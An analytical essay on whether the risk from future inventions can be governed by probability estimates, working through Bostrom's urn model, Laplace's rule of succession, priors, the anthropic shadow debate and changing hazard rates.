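# Is technological development predictable enough to govern by probability?

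## The urn picture of invention and what governing by probability requires

Technology governance means deciding which inventions a society permits, restricts or funds. Much of it relies on probability. Engineers estimate how often a valve will fail, insurers estimate how often a driver will crash, and regulators can use these estimates to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. The estimates depend on records of similar past cases. Inventions that do not yet exist have no such records, and people who study the dangers of new technology disagree about whether anyone can assign these inventions probabilities worth acting on.

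Much of the recent argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. The balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent something once others know how to make it. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, a fair number of grey ones and no black ones, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. In this report, an urn model is any probability model that treats each invention as a draw from an urn whose contents are not fully known.

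### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates the black ball by changing one fact of nuclear history. On the morning of 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had instead taken an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

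Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but he cannot. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the knowledge. Even if he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the dismissed physicists will try to guess the reason, and some who guess correctly will tell others. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. The government might then try to restrict the materials, but batteries are easy to hide and broken glass is everywhere. Eventually, someone who wants to blow up a city will be able to build the bomb in a kitchen.

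The argument depends most on how many people would be willing to cause mass destruction. A few hundred people acting separately could ruin civilization if each destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do such a thing whatever the penalty, out of hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000.

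The actual bomb was a grey ball because of a fact of physics that no government chose. When Szilard first thought of a chain reaction, he could not have inferred that fact from the idea alone.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The informal version of the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. The exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is a world order with three features:

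- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
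- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and in the Great Depression world output fell by perhaps 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he is asking whether life under the present order could turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough.

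An invention could also cause devastation without making destruction easy. A weapon could give such an advantage to whichever state struck first that fear alone would start a war. A cheap and profitable practice could do a little damage each time and ruin the climate once billions of people took it up. Or an experiment could go wrong in a way its designers had no reason to expect. In the first two cases, we can tell very little about the danger from the physics of the invention until we know who holds it and what they stand to gain.

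So the colour of a ball depends partly on the society that draws it. The same device might devastate a world with weak policing but do limited damage in one that could intercept every misuse. Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, for instance when a later protective technology makes an earlier weapon bearable. Anyone estimating the share of black balls therefore has to forecast institutions as well as inventions, which is much harder than the urn picture suggests.

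The hypothesis also does not include a timeframe. It is true whether one ball in twenty is black or one in a billion, though the next draw is fifty million times more likely to be black in the first case. A government deciding what to spend this year needs to know the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in the next year, or from the next invention, given that none has happened so far. Someone could be nearly certain that the world is vulnerable and still think the hazard rate is tiny.

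Bostrom's claims are more modest than readers sometimes suppose. He offers the urn as one way of looking at creativity and says in his first note that the metaphor has important limitations. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He doesn't estimate the number of black balls or a hazard rate.

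### Chance in the world and ignorance in the observer

Calling a draw "random" can mean that nothing yet determines the outcome. Most physicists think radioactive decay is random in this sense, and that no amount of study would reveal when a particular atom will decay. The word can also mean that the outcome is already settled but the person betting on it doesn't know what it is, as with a coin that has landed under a cup. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the probability describes the world in the first and the bettor's knowledge in the second. Much of the dispute over urn models comes from switching between the two meanings.

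In the nuclear cases, the outcome was already fixed but unknown. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Whether the air would ignite depended on the composition of the atmosphere. Physicists on the bomb project calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom imagines a version in which careful calculation had left a 1 per cent probability of ignition, and ten more years of study would have moved that figure to 0 or 100 per cent. The 1 per cent reflects the limits of what the physicists knew at the time. The project's leaders would still have had to weigh it against the chance that Germany would build a bomb first, because they would have had no better estimate when they had to decide.

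An urn model can still apply if the whole course of invention is determined. Suppose a narrow tube holds 100 balls in a fixed order, each representing an invention, and exactly one is black. An observer who knows this but nothing about the order has no reason to favor any position for the black ball, so she gives each a probability of 1/100. She puts the chance of meeting it in the next ten draws at 10/100. If those ten are safe, 90 positions remain and the chance for the eleventh draw is 1/90. Drawing blindly without replacement from a well-shaken urn gives the same probabilities. This somewhat weakens the astronomer Milan Ćirković's complaint that Bostrom treats technology as essentially random.

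The two readings differ on whether research can change the probability. If an atom's decay is truly open, studying the atom further doesn't change the odds. If the probability measures ignorance, research can change it before anyone draws a ball, and two regulators with different evidence can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken. Bostrom relies on this himself. He points out that a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would make no sense with his original urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. So he gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours and ties some of them together with elastic bands. He also notes that the policy survives a strong form of determinism, because even if every possible technology will one day arrive, it can still matter whether the protection arrives before the weapon.

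The observer with the tube knew how many balls there were and that one of them was black. A real regulator knows neither, so she needs a prior, a set of probabilities for how many black balls there might be that she holds before seeing the evidence in question. Her ignorance doesn't determine which prior is right, so somebody has to choose one and defend the choice.

### What a regulator needs the number for

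Bostrom writes that the reason for wanting stronger policing and global governance has a strength "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. He weighs it, in other words, as an expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On the simplest version of that rule, a safeguard that costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of a loss L from p to q is worth having when

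(p − q) × L > C.

At the threshold of devastation, the loss is half of world output for ten years, or five years' worth of output. A safeguard that removed the danger entirely and cost 1 per cent of world output a year would break even if the yearly probability of devastation were 0.01 ÷ 5, or 1 in 500. That cost is a little above what Bostrom thinks one scheme of universal monitoring might come to. The calculation leaves out deaths, economic growth, any discounting of later losses and any loss of liberty from the safeguard, so 1 in 500 should not be taken as a finding, but it gives an idea of how accurate the probability estimate has to be. At 1 in 50 the safeguard saves ten times its cost, and at 1 in 5,000 it costs ten times what it saves. An estimate that is off by a factor of three will often still lead to the right decision, but one that could be off by a factor of a hundred in either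 direction is of no use to the regulator.

Setting a tolerable level of risk is more demanding. If a legislature decides to accept, say, a one-in-a-million chance per year of a devastating accident from some line of research, someone has to show that the research falls below that limit. This requires an accurate estimate of the absolute size of a very small probability, because the risk isn't weighed against a large benefit that would make errors in the estimate matter less.

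Ranking dangers or remedies requires the least information about probability. A regulator with a fixed budget needs to know which measure removes more risk, and ratios are enough for that. Bostrom, for example, thinks that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would more likely reduce the danger from easily made weapons by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, or therefore how many willing users it would take, so he spreads his probability evenly over several orders of magnitude, treating one, ten, a hundred and a thousand users as about equally likely requirements. Halving the number of willing people moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which covers 10 per cent of the probability if the range of requirements spans three orders and 5 per cent if it spans six. This reasoning uses no record of past cases, yet it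 gives usable advice about where effort would be wasted. The advice is only as reliable as the assumption of an even spread, for which Bostrom argues briefly and offers no data.

### Risk, uncertainty and two urns

Economists have long asked whether such a spread should be called a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar instances.

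Knight argued that a business can operate without knowing how any single venture will turn out, provided it knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Over many ventures, the losses become a fixed cost, like rent. The distinction therefore does not depend on foreseeing particular events. By that standard, a government would not need to know which invention comes next, but it would need a complete list of possible inventions, which statisticians call a sample space, and the probability of each.

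Governing by probability would also require many ventures. An insurer can cover the loss of one house because thousands of others do not burn, but a civilization that draws a black ball has no other civilizations to average over. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any one gamble as wholly isolated, and the only exception he allowed was a decision that staked a person's whole fortune or life.

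Knight also conceded that when only one instance is at issue, the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because people express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials and feel towards it as they would towards any other odds. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage later went further, treating a probability as a degree of belief that shows in the bets a person will accept. If someone's bets are orderly enough, an observer can work out their probabilities for any event, even one with no statistics behind it, and Knight's uncertainty shrinks or disappears. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that Knight's distinction added much.

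Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a bet involving two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer to draw from Urn II whether they are betting on red or black.

No probability fits that pair of choices. If r is the probability of drawing red from Urn I, preferring Urn II for red implies that r is less than one half. Preferring Urn II for black implies that 1 − r is less than one half, so r must be more than one half. Ellsberg acknowledged that he gathered these answers informally, and he noted a small minority with the opposite preferences, which lead to the same contradiction. He was interested in the otherwise reasonable people who kept to their choices after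 thinking them over. He wrote that they don't expect the worst but act conservatively, as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates.

One can read this as a lapse, and Ellsberg reports that the statistician Howard Raiffa was inclined to prescribe more training in Savage's axioms. A regulator can adopt a probability of one half for Urn I without contradicting herself. But a single probability shows only which way the evidence leans, and she has every reason to care how much evidence there is. Ten reds in a row from Urn I ought to change her mind, whereas her one half for Urn II would stay the same after any number of draws (with each ball put back).

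Bostrom's urn resembles Urn I, but we know less about its contents. Anyone betting on Urn I knows that it holds 100 balls of two colours. The colours of inventions form a complete list only because "white, grey or black" covers everything by definition. A list of the technologies themselves is not complete by definition, and Knight allowed for occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement.

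### Three things "predictable" can mean

People who disagree about whether technology is predictable are often answering different questions. One is how fast technology improves, such as what a known device will cost or how well it will perform some years from now. Another is what will be invented, including new kinds of devices. A third is what harm an invention will do once people have it. The evidence on each question comes from different places, and a good forecasting record on one does not carry over to the others. The history of nuclear fission, which Bostrom tells in some detail, shows that a single technology can be much more predictable in one of these respects than in another.

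Experts predicted nuclear inventions badly at first and then rather well. Rutherford, who knew as much about the nucleus as anyone living, ruled out getting useful energy from it, and Szilard then thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. Once that principle was known, the next steps were not hard to foresee. Szilard expected others to have the same idea. British scientists were looking into a bomb before the American project began. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the war, and spying seems to have sped this up by no more than a year or two.

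Predictions of performance also have a mixed record. In 1954 American physicists expected a new bomb design, tested as Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed more. Their range allowed for error in the calculation but not in that assumption. Bomb material, by contrast, remained difficult to make for decades, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. Ordinary improvements can make an existing technology more dangerous, which in the urn picture means that a grey ball can darken after someone has drawn it. So Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or smaller plant would remove part of what has kept the number of nuclear powers low.

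Harm was the hardest to foresee. The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the air, but war planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. People still disagree about how likely nuclear war was. President Kennedy thought afterwards that the Cuban missile crisis had carried between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of it. In 2013 Lundgren estimated from a record of near misses that the two superpowers had a less than even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. The prominent international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was very low throughout. The physics of nuclear weapons is well understood, the events are over, and many of the archives are now open, yet these estimates still differ enough that the same safeguard would be worth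 its cost under some and not under others.

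## Estimating the danger from a record without catastrophe

Any estimate of the danger has to make something of the fact that no black ball has turned up so far. In the simplest case, each draw has the same known chance p of being black, whatever came before it. The chance that m draws are all safe is then (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one black ball among them is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

A yearly chance of 1 in 500, the break-even figure for a safeguard that costs 1 per cent of world output, adds up to 18 per cent over a century.

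Nobody knows p, but the same formula shows which values are hard to reconcile with a clean record. If p were 1 per cent a year, the probability of 250 clean years would be only 8 per cent. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 78 per cent, and at 1 in a million almost 100 per cent. So 250 clean years are strong evidence against a large yearly chance but barely help distinguish between two small ones. A common statistical convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the observed record less than 5 per cent likely, which here excludes yearly chances above about 1.2 per cent. A chance of 1.2 per cent a year would still mean a 70 per cent chance of a black ball in the next century. The record also cannot confirm Bostrom's remark that we "have just been lucky", because surviving took luck only if p was high.

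### Laplace's rule

To get a single figure from the record, an observer needs a prior over the possible values of p. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known case in the eighteenth century. It treats the draws as exchangeable, meaning that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of black balls are equally probable. Bruno de Finetti later proved that anyone who treats an endless sequence this way is reasoning as if there were one fixed, unknown p. Exchangeability fails if one invention changes the odds of the next. Laplace also assumed a uniform prior, in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

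For a given p, the chance of n clean draws is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m clean draws is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m draws are clean, given that n already were: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is whatever remains:

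m/(n + m + 1).

This result also follows without calculus. Suppose p is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each draw is another random point, which is black if it lands to the left of p. After n draws without a black ball, p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. When m more points are added, the leftmost of all n + m + 1 points is equally likely to be any of them, and a black ball has appeared exactly when that leftmost point is one of the m new points.

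Laplace's rule is for people who know nothing about a process except its record. His example was the sunrise. After 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million sunrises, the rule gives odds of roughly 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what regulates the days.

### The next century, counted four ways

In 2020 Robert Harling applied Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn and calculated the chance of a black ball in the next hundred years. If each year is a draw and invention began 10,000 years ago, the chance is 100/10,101, or about 1 per cent. If only the last 250 years count, it is 100/351, or 28 per cent.

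Harling also tried counting each year of a person's life as a draw, instead of each calendar year, since more people presumably means more inventions. The next century would then hold about 10^12 draws (ten billion people for a hundred years), compared with roughly 0.6 × 10^12 so far, and the chance rises to 62 per cent. If draws are proportional to economic output instead, it reaches 90 per cent, because he expects the next century to produce about nine times as much as the entire past period he counts.

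The exposure measure is what someone counts as a draw. Once n and m are large, the 1 in Laplace's formula hardly matters, and the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio m/n. Changing the unit doesn't affect that ratio, so counting the 250 years as 3,000 months and the next century as 1,200 only moves the result from 28.5 to 28.6 per cent. Harling's four answers differ by as much as a factor of ninety because changing the exposure measure changes the ratio. A regulator considering the safeguard would reject it on the first answer and adopt it on any of the other three.

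The output measure has an odd consequence. Suppose output has always grown at a steady rate g and will go on doing so for T years. Then m/n is e^(gT) − 1, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of

1 − e^(−gT).

The estimate of danger no longer depends on the length of the clean record, only on forecast economic growth. Harling's 90 per cent corresponds to growth of about 2.3 per cent a year. On the same assumption, an economist in 1920 would have given a 90 per cent chance of a black ball by 2020, and an economist in 1820 would have given the same chance of one by 1920.

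A count of 10,000 calendar years would have given the century after 1920 a 99 per cent chance of passing without catastrophe, while the output measure gave it 10 per cent, so the outcome favours the calendar by about ten to one. But a period without catastrophe always favours whichever measure predicted the least danger, even if the danger really did grow with output and people were lucky. A better argument for a measure would be an explanation of what makes dangerous inventions more frequent. Counting calendar years looks weak by that standard, since it treats a year of Neolithic farming as equal to a year of modern laboratory research. Counting output is better but incomplete, because much output has nothing to do with invention.

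Forecasters of a single invention face the same choice. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson starts from Laplace's rule to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He considers counting the failed attempts so far by years, researcher-years or computing power. In the version on Open Philanthropy's site, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8 per cent, and other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. The forecast is now old, but the width of the range matters here because he attributed it to highly subjective judgments about which past cases are relevant.

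Davidson also pointed out, in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, that the length of a trial does make a large difference in the first years of an effort. With no record, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. The chance of success within thirty years is therefore 1/2 if a trial lasts thirty years, 30/31 if it lasts one year and almost exactly 1 if it lasts a day. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* adds that the rule should do especially badly where the record is short but other knowledge suggests a long wait.

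This matters for the urn if the relevant record is short. If someone thinks that only inventions since 1945 could have destroyed civilization, her record is about 80 years without a catastrophe, and the rule gives a 55 per cent chance of a black ball in the next hundred years. Davidson's remedy is to replace the uniform prior with assumptions that someone can defend separately, including the chance of success on the first trial, the date when the trials began and how quickly failures should lower the estimate.

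### What the prior assumes

Laplace's prior also assumes that the urn holds a black ball. It spreads probability smoothly over every value of p, which leaves none for p being exactly zero. As m grows, m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1 however long the clean record is. Using the rule therefore means assuming that humanity is certain to draw a black ball if it keeps drawing for long enough. Given that assumption, the rule can help estimate when this will happen, but it can't be used to argue that a black ball exists.

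Scientists had the same trouble with general laws, because under a smooth prior no number of confirming cases could make an exact law probable. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the solution to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who between 1919 and 1923 proposed giving a general law its own share of the initial probability. In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane assigned some probability to one exact value and spread the rest smoothly over the others. Jeffreys later described his own version as putting half the probability on a constant being zero and spreading the other half over a range of values.

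Apply this to the urn. Give a probability of 1/2 to there being no black balls, and spread the other 1/2 uniformly over p as Laplace did. An empty urn was certain to produce 250 clean years, while the uniform alternative gave them a chance of 1/251. After the 250 years, the probability of an empty urn is therefore

1/(1 + 1/251) = 251/252,

or 99.6 per cent. The other 1/252 still carries Laplace's chance of 100/351 for the next century. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 per cent, down from 28, on the same record with the same exposure measure. For the coming year alone, the chance falls from 1 in 252 to about 1 in 63,500. The safeguard would save about twice its cost on the first figure and cost more than a hundred times what it saves on the second.

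The record is weaker evidence for an empty urn than the figure of 251/252 suggests. That probability is surprisingly high for a record of only 250 years, and it depends heavily on comparing the empty urn with an implausible alternative. The uniform prior gives even odds that the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent. Almost nobody believes that, and the first few years without a catastrophe refute it.

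Anyone can check this by changing the alternative to the empty urn. Suppose the other half of the probability covers only yearly chances between 0 and 1 per cent. Given the record, the probability that the urn is empty is then about 73 per cent, and the chance of a black ball in the next century is 7 per cent. Another option is to remove the separate probability for an empty urn and give equal weight to each order of magnitude of the yearly chance, as Bostrom does for the number of people it would take to destroy civilization. If the yearly chance can range from 1 in a million to certainty, this prior gives a 4 per cent chance of a black ball in the next century.

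| Prior for the yearly chance of a black ball | Chance in the next century after 250 clean years |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (Laplace) | 28% |
| 1% on an empty urn, the rest uniform | 8% |
| 10% on an empty urn, the rest uniform | 1% |
| 50% on an empty urn, the rest uniform | 0.1% |
| 50% on an empty urn, the rest uniform from 0 to 1% a year | 7% |
| Equal weight to each order of magnitude from 1 in a million to 1 | 4% |

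Putting half the probability on an empty urn also makes the choice of unit matter again. Counting in months instead of years cuts the estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, and counting in decades raises it to 1 per cent. A uniform prior on the chance per month allows for far more frequent disasters than a uniform prior on the chance per decade, so the same clean record is stronger evidence that the urn is empty.

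More clean years would not settle which prior is right. The probability of 250 clean years is 100 per cent if the urn is empty and 97.5 per cent if the yearly chance of drawing a black ball is 1 in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 clean years to favour the empty urn by twenty to one. A black ball would settle the matter immediately, but too late to help, so useful evidence would have to come from something other than the count of clean years.

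Haldane had such evidence when he studied how often two genes of a primrose, *Primula sinensis*, separate in inheritance. Genes on different chromosomes separate exactly half the time, and genes on the same chromosome separate less often. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so he assigned a prior probability of 11/12 to a rate of exactly one half. He then considered a family of 400 seedlings in which the genes had separated in 160, which reduced that probability to under 3 per cent.

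We have no equivalent of Haldane's chromosome count for estimating whether the urn contains a black ball. Physics can show that a particular device won't work, as it did for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. That justifies a very low probability for that device, but not for inventions that nobody has yet thought of. Favourable physics alone would not rule out black balls either, since a ball's colour also depends on society. One half is a convenient figure for someone with no reason to lean either way, but it isn't based on evidence about the urn.

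### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Laplace's rule lowers the estimated danger with each year that passes without a catastrophe. Some philosophers and astronomers object that no one could have observed a different record. If an invention had killed everyone in 1850, no one would be here to examine the record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the objection a mathematical form. They take a past disaster that had a chance P of happening and that humanity had a chance Q of surviving. Among the histories that still contain people, the disaster happened in a share of

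PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people about 74,000 years ago. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, the share is 1/11, so survivors who judge the danger by their own past would put it 5.5 times too low. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events certain to extinguish humanity.

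They were writing mainly about natural hazards. They argued that the bias arises when a hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, is still quite uncertain, and has a frequency that scientists estimate largely from records on Earth. Astronomers can partly escape it by looking elsewhere, for example by counting asteroids through telescopes instead of relying on craters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets to limit the rate of cosmic disasters. If such disasters were frequent, observers would tend to live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck, but Earth formed rather late. We can't make a similar comparison for inventions, because nobody has observed another technological civilization.

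If the objection is right and survivors must treat their survival as given, then for an invention that would kill everyone, they can learn nothing about p from the 250 clean years and are left with their prior. On Laplace's uniform prior, the chance of catastrophe in the next century is then 100/101, or 99 per cent, so discarding the evidence leads to an extreme forecast rather than a cautious one.

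Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors should still treat their record as evidence. He agrees that, given survival, the past probably contains fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. In the volcano example, imagine that people look back over twenty periods and find eruptions in about 1 in 11 of them. Survivors would typically see that frequency if the true chance per period were 1/2. But with a 1/2 chance of eruption and a 1/10 chance of surviving each one, humanity would have lasted twenty periods only about six times in a million. With a true chance of 1/11, it would have lasted that long 18 times in a hundred. When both effects are included, the best estimate is the observed frequency. Thomas says that Ćirković and colleagues neglect a base rate, like a doctor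 who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is.

He supports this by imagining an observer called Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so when she finds that it hasn't, she can count this as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything relevant that she knows. The only difference is who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate. Jack's evidence is no weaker just because he could not have found different evidence.

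If probabilities are to guide decisions, survival should count as evidence about the danger. Suppose someone must choose between two revolvers without knowing which is which. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. She picks one, pulls the trigger at her own head and survives, then must do it again with either gun. Players who keep their first gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in a thousand. If she did not treat her survival as evidence about which gun she had picked, she would have no reason to keep it.

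Thomas's case rests on a step he expects to be controversial, which is that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are. Some philosophers start instead from an imagined state in which a person doesn't yet know which of all the people in history she is. If she matches her beliefs to the chances in that state, then learning her identity raises the probability of histories with fewer people, and so of early catastrophe. I think any regulator should still give Thomas's conclusion more weight, because the alternative would make ordinary estimates about coins depend on how many people will ever live.

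The shadow still has defenders. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that it implies a further danger, which he calls anthropic fragility. If survivors have come through against the odds, a sterilizing natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and an unexpectedly small human action, such as a modest invention, could set it off as a pin bursts a stretched balloon. The argument depends on the step that Thomas rejects, which is that survivors should discount their own survival.

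The dispute matters much less for Bostrom's main hypothesis, because he leaves extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, to a separate version. A disaster at his usual threshold, which is the death of 15 per cent of people, would leave most of humanity alive to observe it. Even if humanity had only a 90 per cent chance of surviving such a disaster, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, with P again at 1/2, would give a correction of about 6 per cent, which is negligible next to Harling's spread from 1 to 90 per cent.

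The record is also clean only under a particular definition of a black ball. Bostrom counts none so far because no human civilization appears to have been destroyed by its own inventions. He grants that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. The colonization of Australia and Tasmania falls largely within the last 250 years. Counting it as a single black ball would raise the chance of another in the next century from 28 to 49 per cent under Laplace's rule, but the estimate would then be for the ruin of some society rather than of the whole world.

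## When one invention changes the odds of the next

Inventions depend on one another, so the chance of a black ball may rise or fall as invention goes on. Nobody could design a reactor before someone had thought of a chain reaction, and a virus that would have killed millions in 1900 may do little harm to a vaccinated population. Laplace's rule does not account for this. It treats inventions as draws from an urn that never changes, so a run of safe inventions can change only the observer's estimate of the risk.

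Patent records show some of this dependence. In *Modeling innovation ecosystem dynamics through interacting reinforced Bernoulli processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues fitted a model of mutual influence to US patent families from 1980 to 2018, judging each invention's success by later citations. Success in one category of technology raised the chance of success in others, but the influence was below the maximum the model allows. Citations measure how useful an invention was to later inventors, so the result shows that inventions build on one another but not whether they become more dangerous.

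### Inventions that protect against others

Some of Bostrom's critics object that in the simple urn, where each ball's colour is fixed and independent of the rest, no earlier invention can make a later one safer, though Bostrom himself accepts that inventions can do this. They add that surveillance is only one antidote among many. Cheap vaccines, better masks or improvements to the human immune system could also make an engineered virus less dangerous. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, the danger is drawing the ball before its antidote, and a society that stops drawing may never find it.

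A milder proposal keeps the urn model, but each protective invention drawn makes the dangerous ones still in the urn less dangerous. For example, a century of medical progress has arguably lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by people. On this view, continued invention need not end in disaster, provided that enough of the beneficial inventions are protective.

The critics conclude that wide and fast research reduces risk, because drawing several balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. The effect is real but small. If 100 balls in random order include one black ball and its only antidote, someone who draws one at a time gets the antidote first half the time. Someone who draws ten at a time has a 9/99 chance of getting both in the same handful, which raises the chance that the antidote comes no later than the black ball from 50 to 54.5 per cent.

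That calculation also counts a tie as safe. Discovering a vaccine does not vaccinate eight billion people, whereas a weapon may need to be used only once. Speed helps more if the black ball has already come out and does its damage gradually. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster, a ten-year wait for the antidote carries a risk of 9.6 per cent and a five-year wait 4.9 per cent. But faster research shortens only the part of the wait that consists of research, and leaves the building of factories and the distribution of doses much as they were. The whole argument also assumes that an affordable antidote exists for every black ball, which nobody has shown. (Whether governments can speed up the protective inventions selectively is a question of policy and comes later.)

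### Falling and rising hazard rates

Suppose protection does lower the danger over time. How much this helps depends on how quickly the hazard rate falls. If the rates in successive decades are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a decade, the chance of one within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, and over unlimited time it is certain. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each decade, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81, the total over all future time is only about 9.5 per cent, and roughly half of that comes in the first seventy years.

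The outcomes differ because the falling rates add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, while the sum of the constant rates grows without limit. As long as no single rate reaches 100 per cent, a civilization has some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of its hazard rates is finite. For small rates, the probability of survival is close to e raised to minus the sum, which here is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent.

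Catastrophe can be certain in the long run even if its rate keeps falling. If the rate is 1 per cent in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the rates add up without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually. Laplace's rule also makes a black ball inevitable, because the yearly chance falls too slowly, from 1/252 to 1/253 to 1/254 and so on.

"In the end" can be a very long time, though. In the example that starts at 1 per cent, the risk over 1,000 years is about 5 per cent, lower than in the case with the finite sum, and it reaches one half only after about 10^30 decades. Whether the infinite series converges matters for questions about the fate of humanity, but hardly at all for next year's regulations, because a government cares about the sum over the years it can influence.

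The hazard rate could also rise if advancing technology gives more people destructive tools faster than protection spreads. If the rate starts at 1 per cent a decade and grows by a tenth of its value each decade, the total risk rises above 50 per cent in about 220 years, compared with about 690 years if the rate stays at 1 per cent.

The clean record is weak evidence that the rate has been rising rather than falling. Suppose the rate today is 1 per cent a decade. If it has been rising by a tenth each decade, it was very low in the past, and the chance of 250 clean years was 91 per cent. If it has always been 1 per cent, the chance was 78 per cent. If it has been falling by a tenth each decade, earlier generations faced far more danger than we do, and the chance was only 26 per cent. The ratio between the rising and falling cases, about three and a half to one, is too small to settle the question,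 and good reasons to believe in protection could easily outweigh it.

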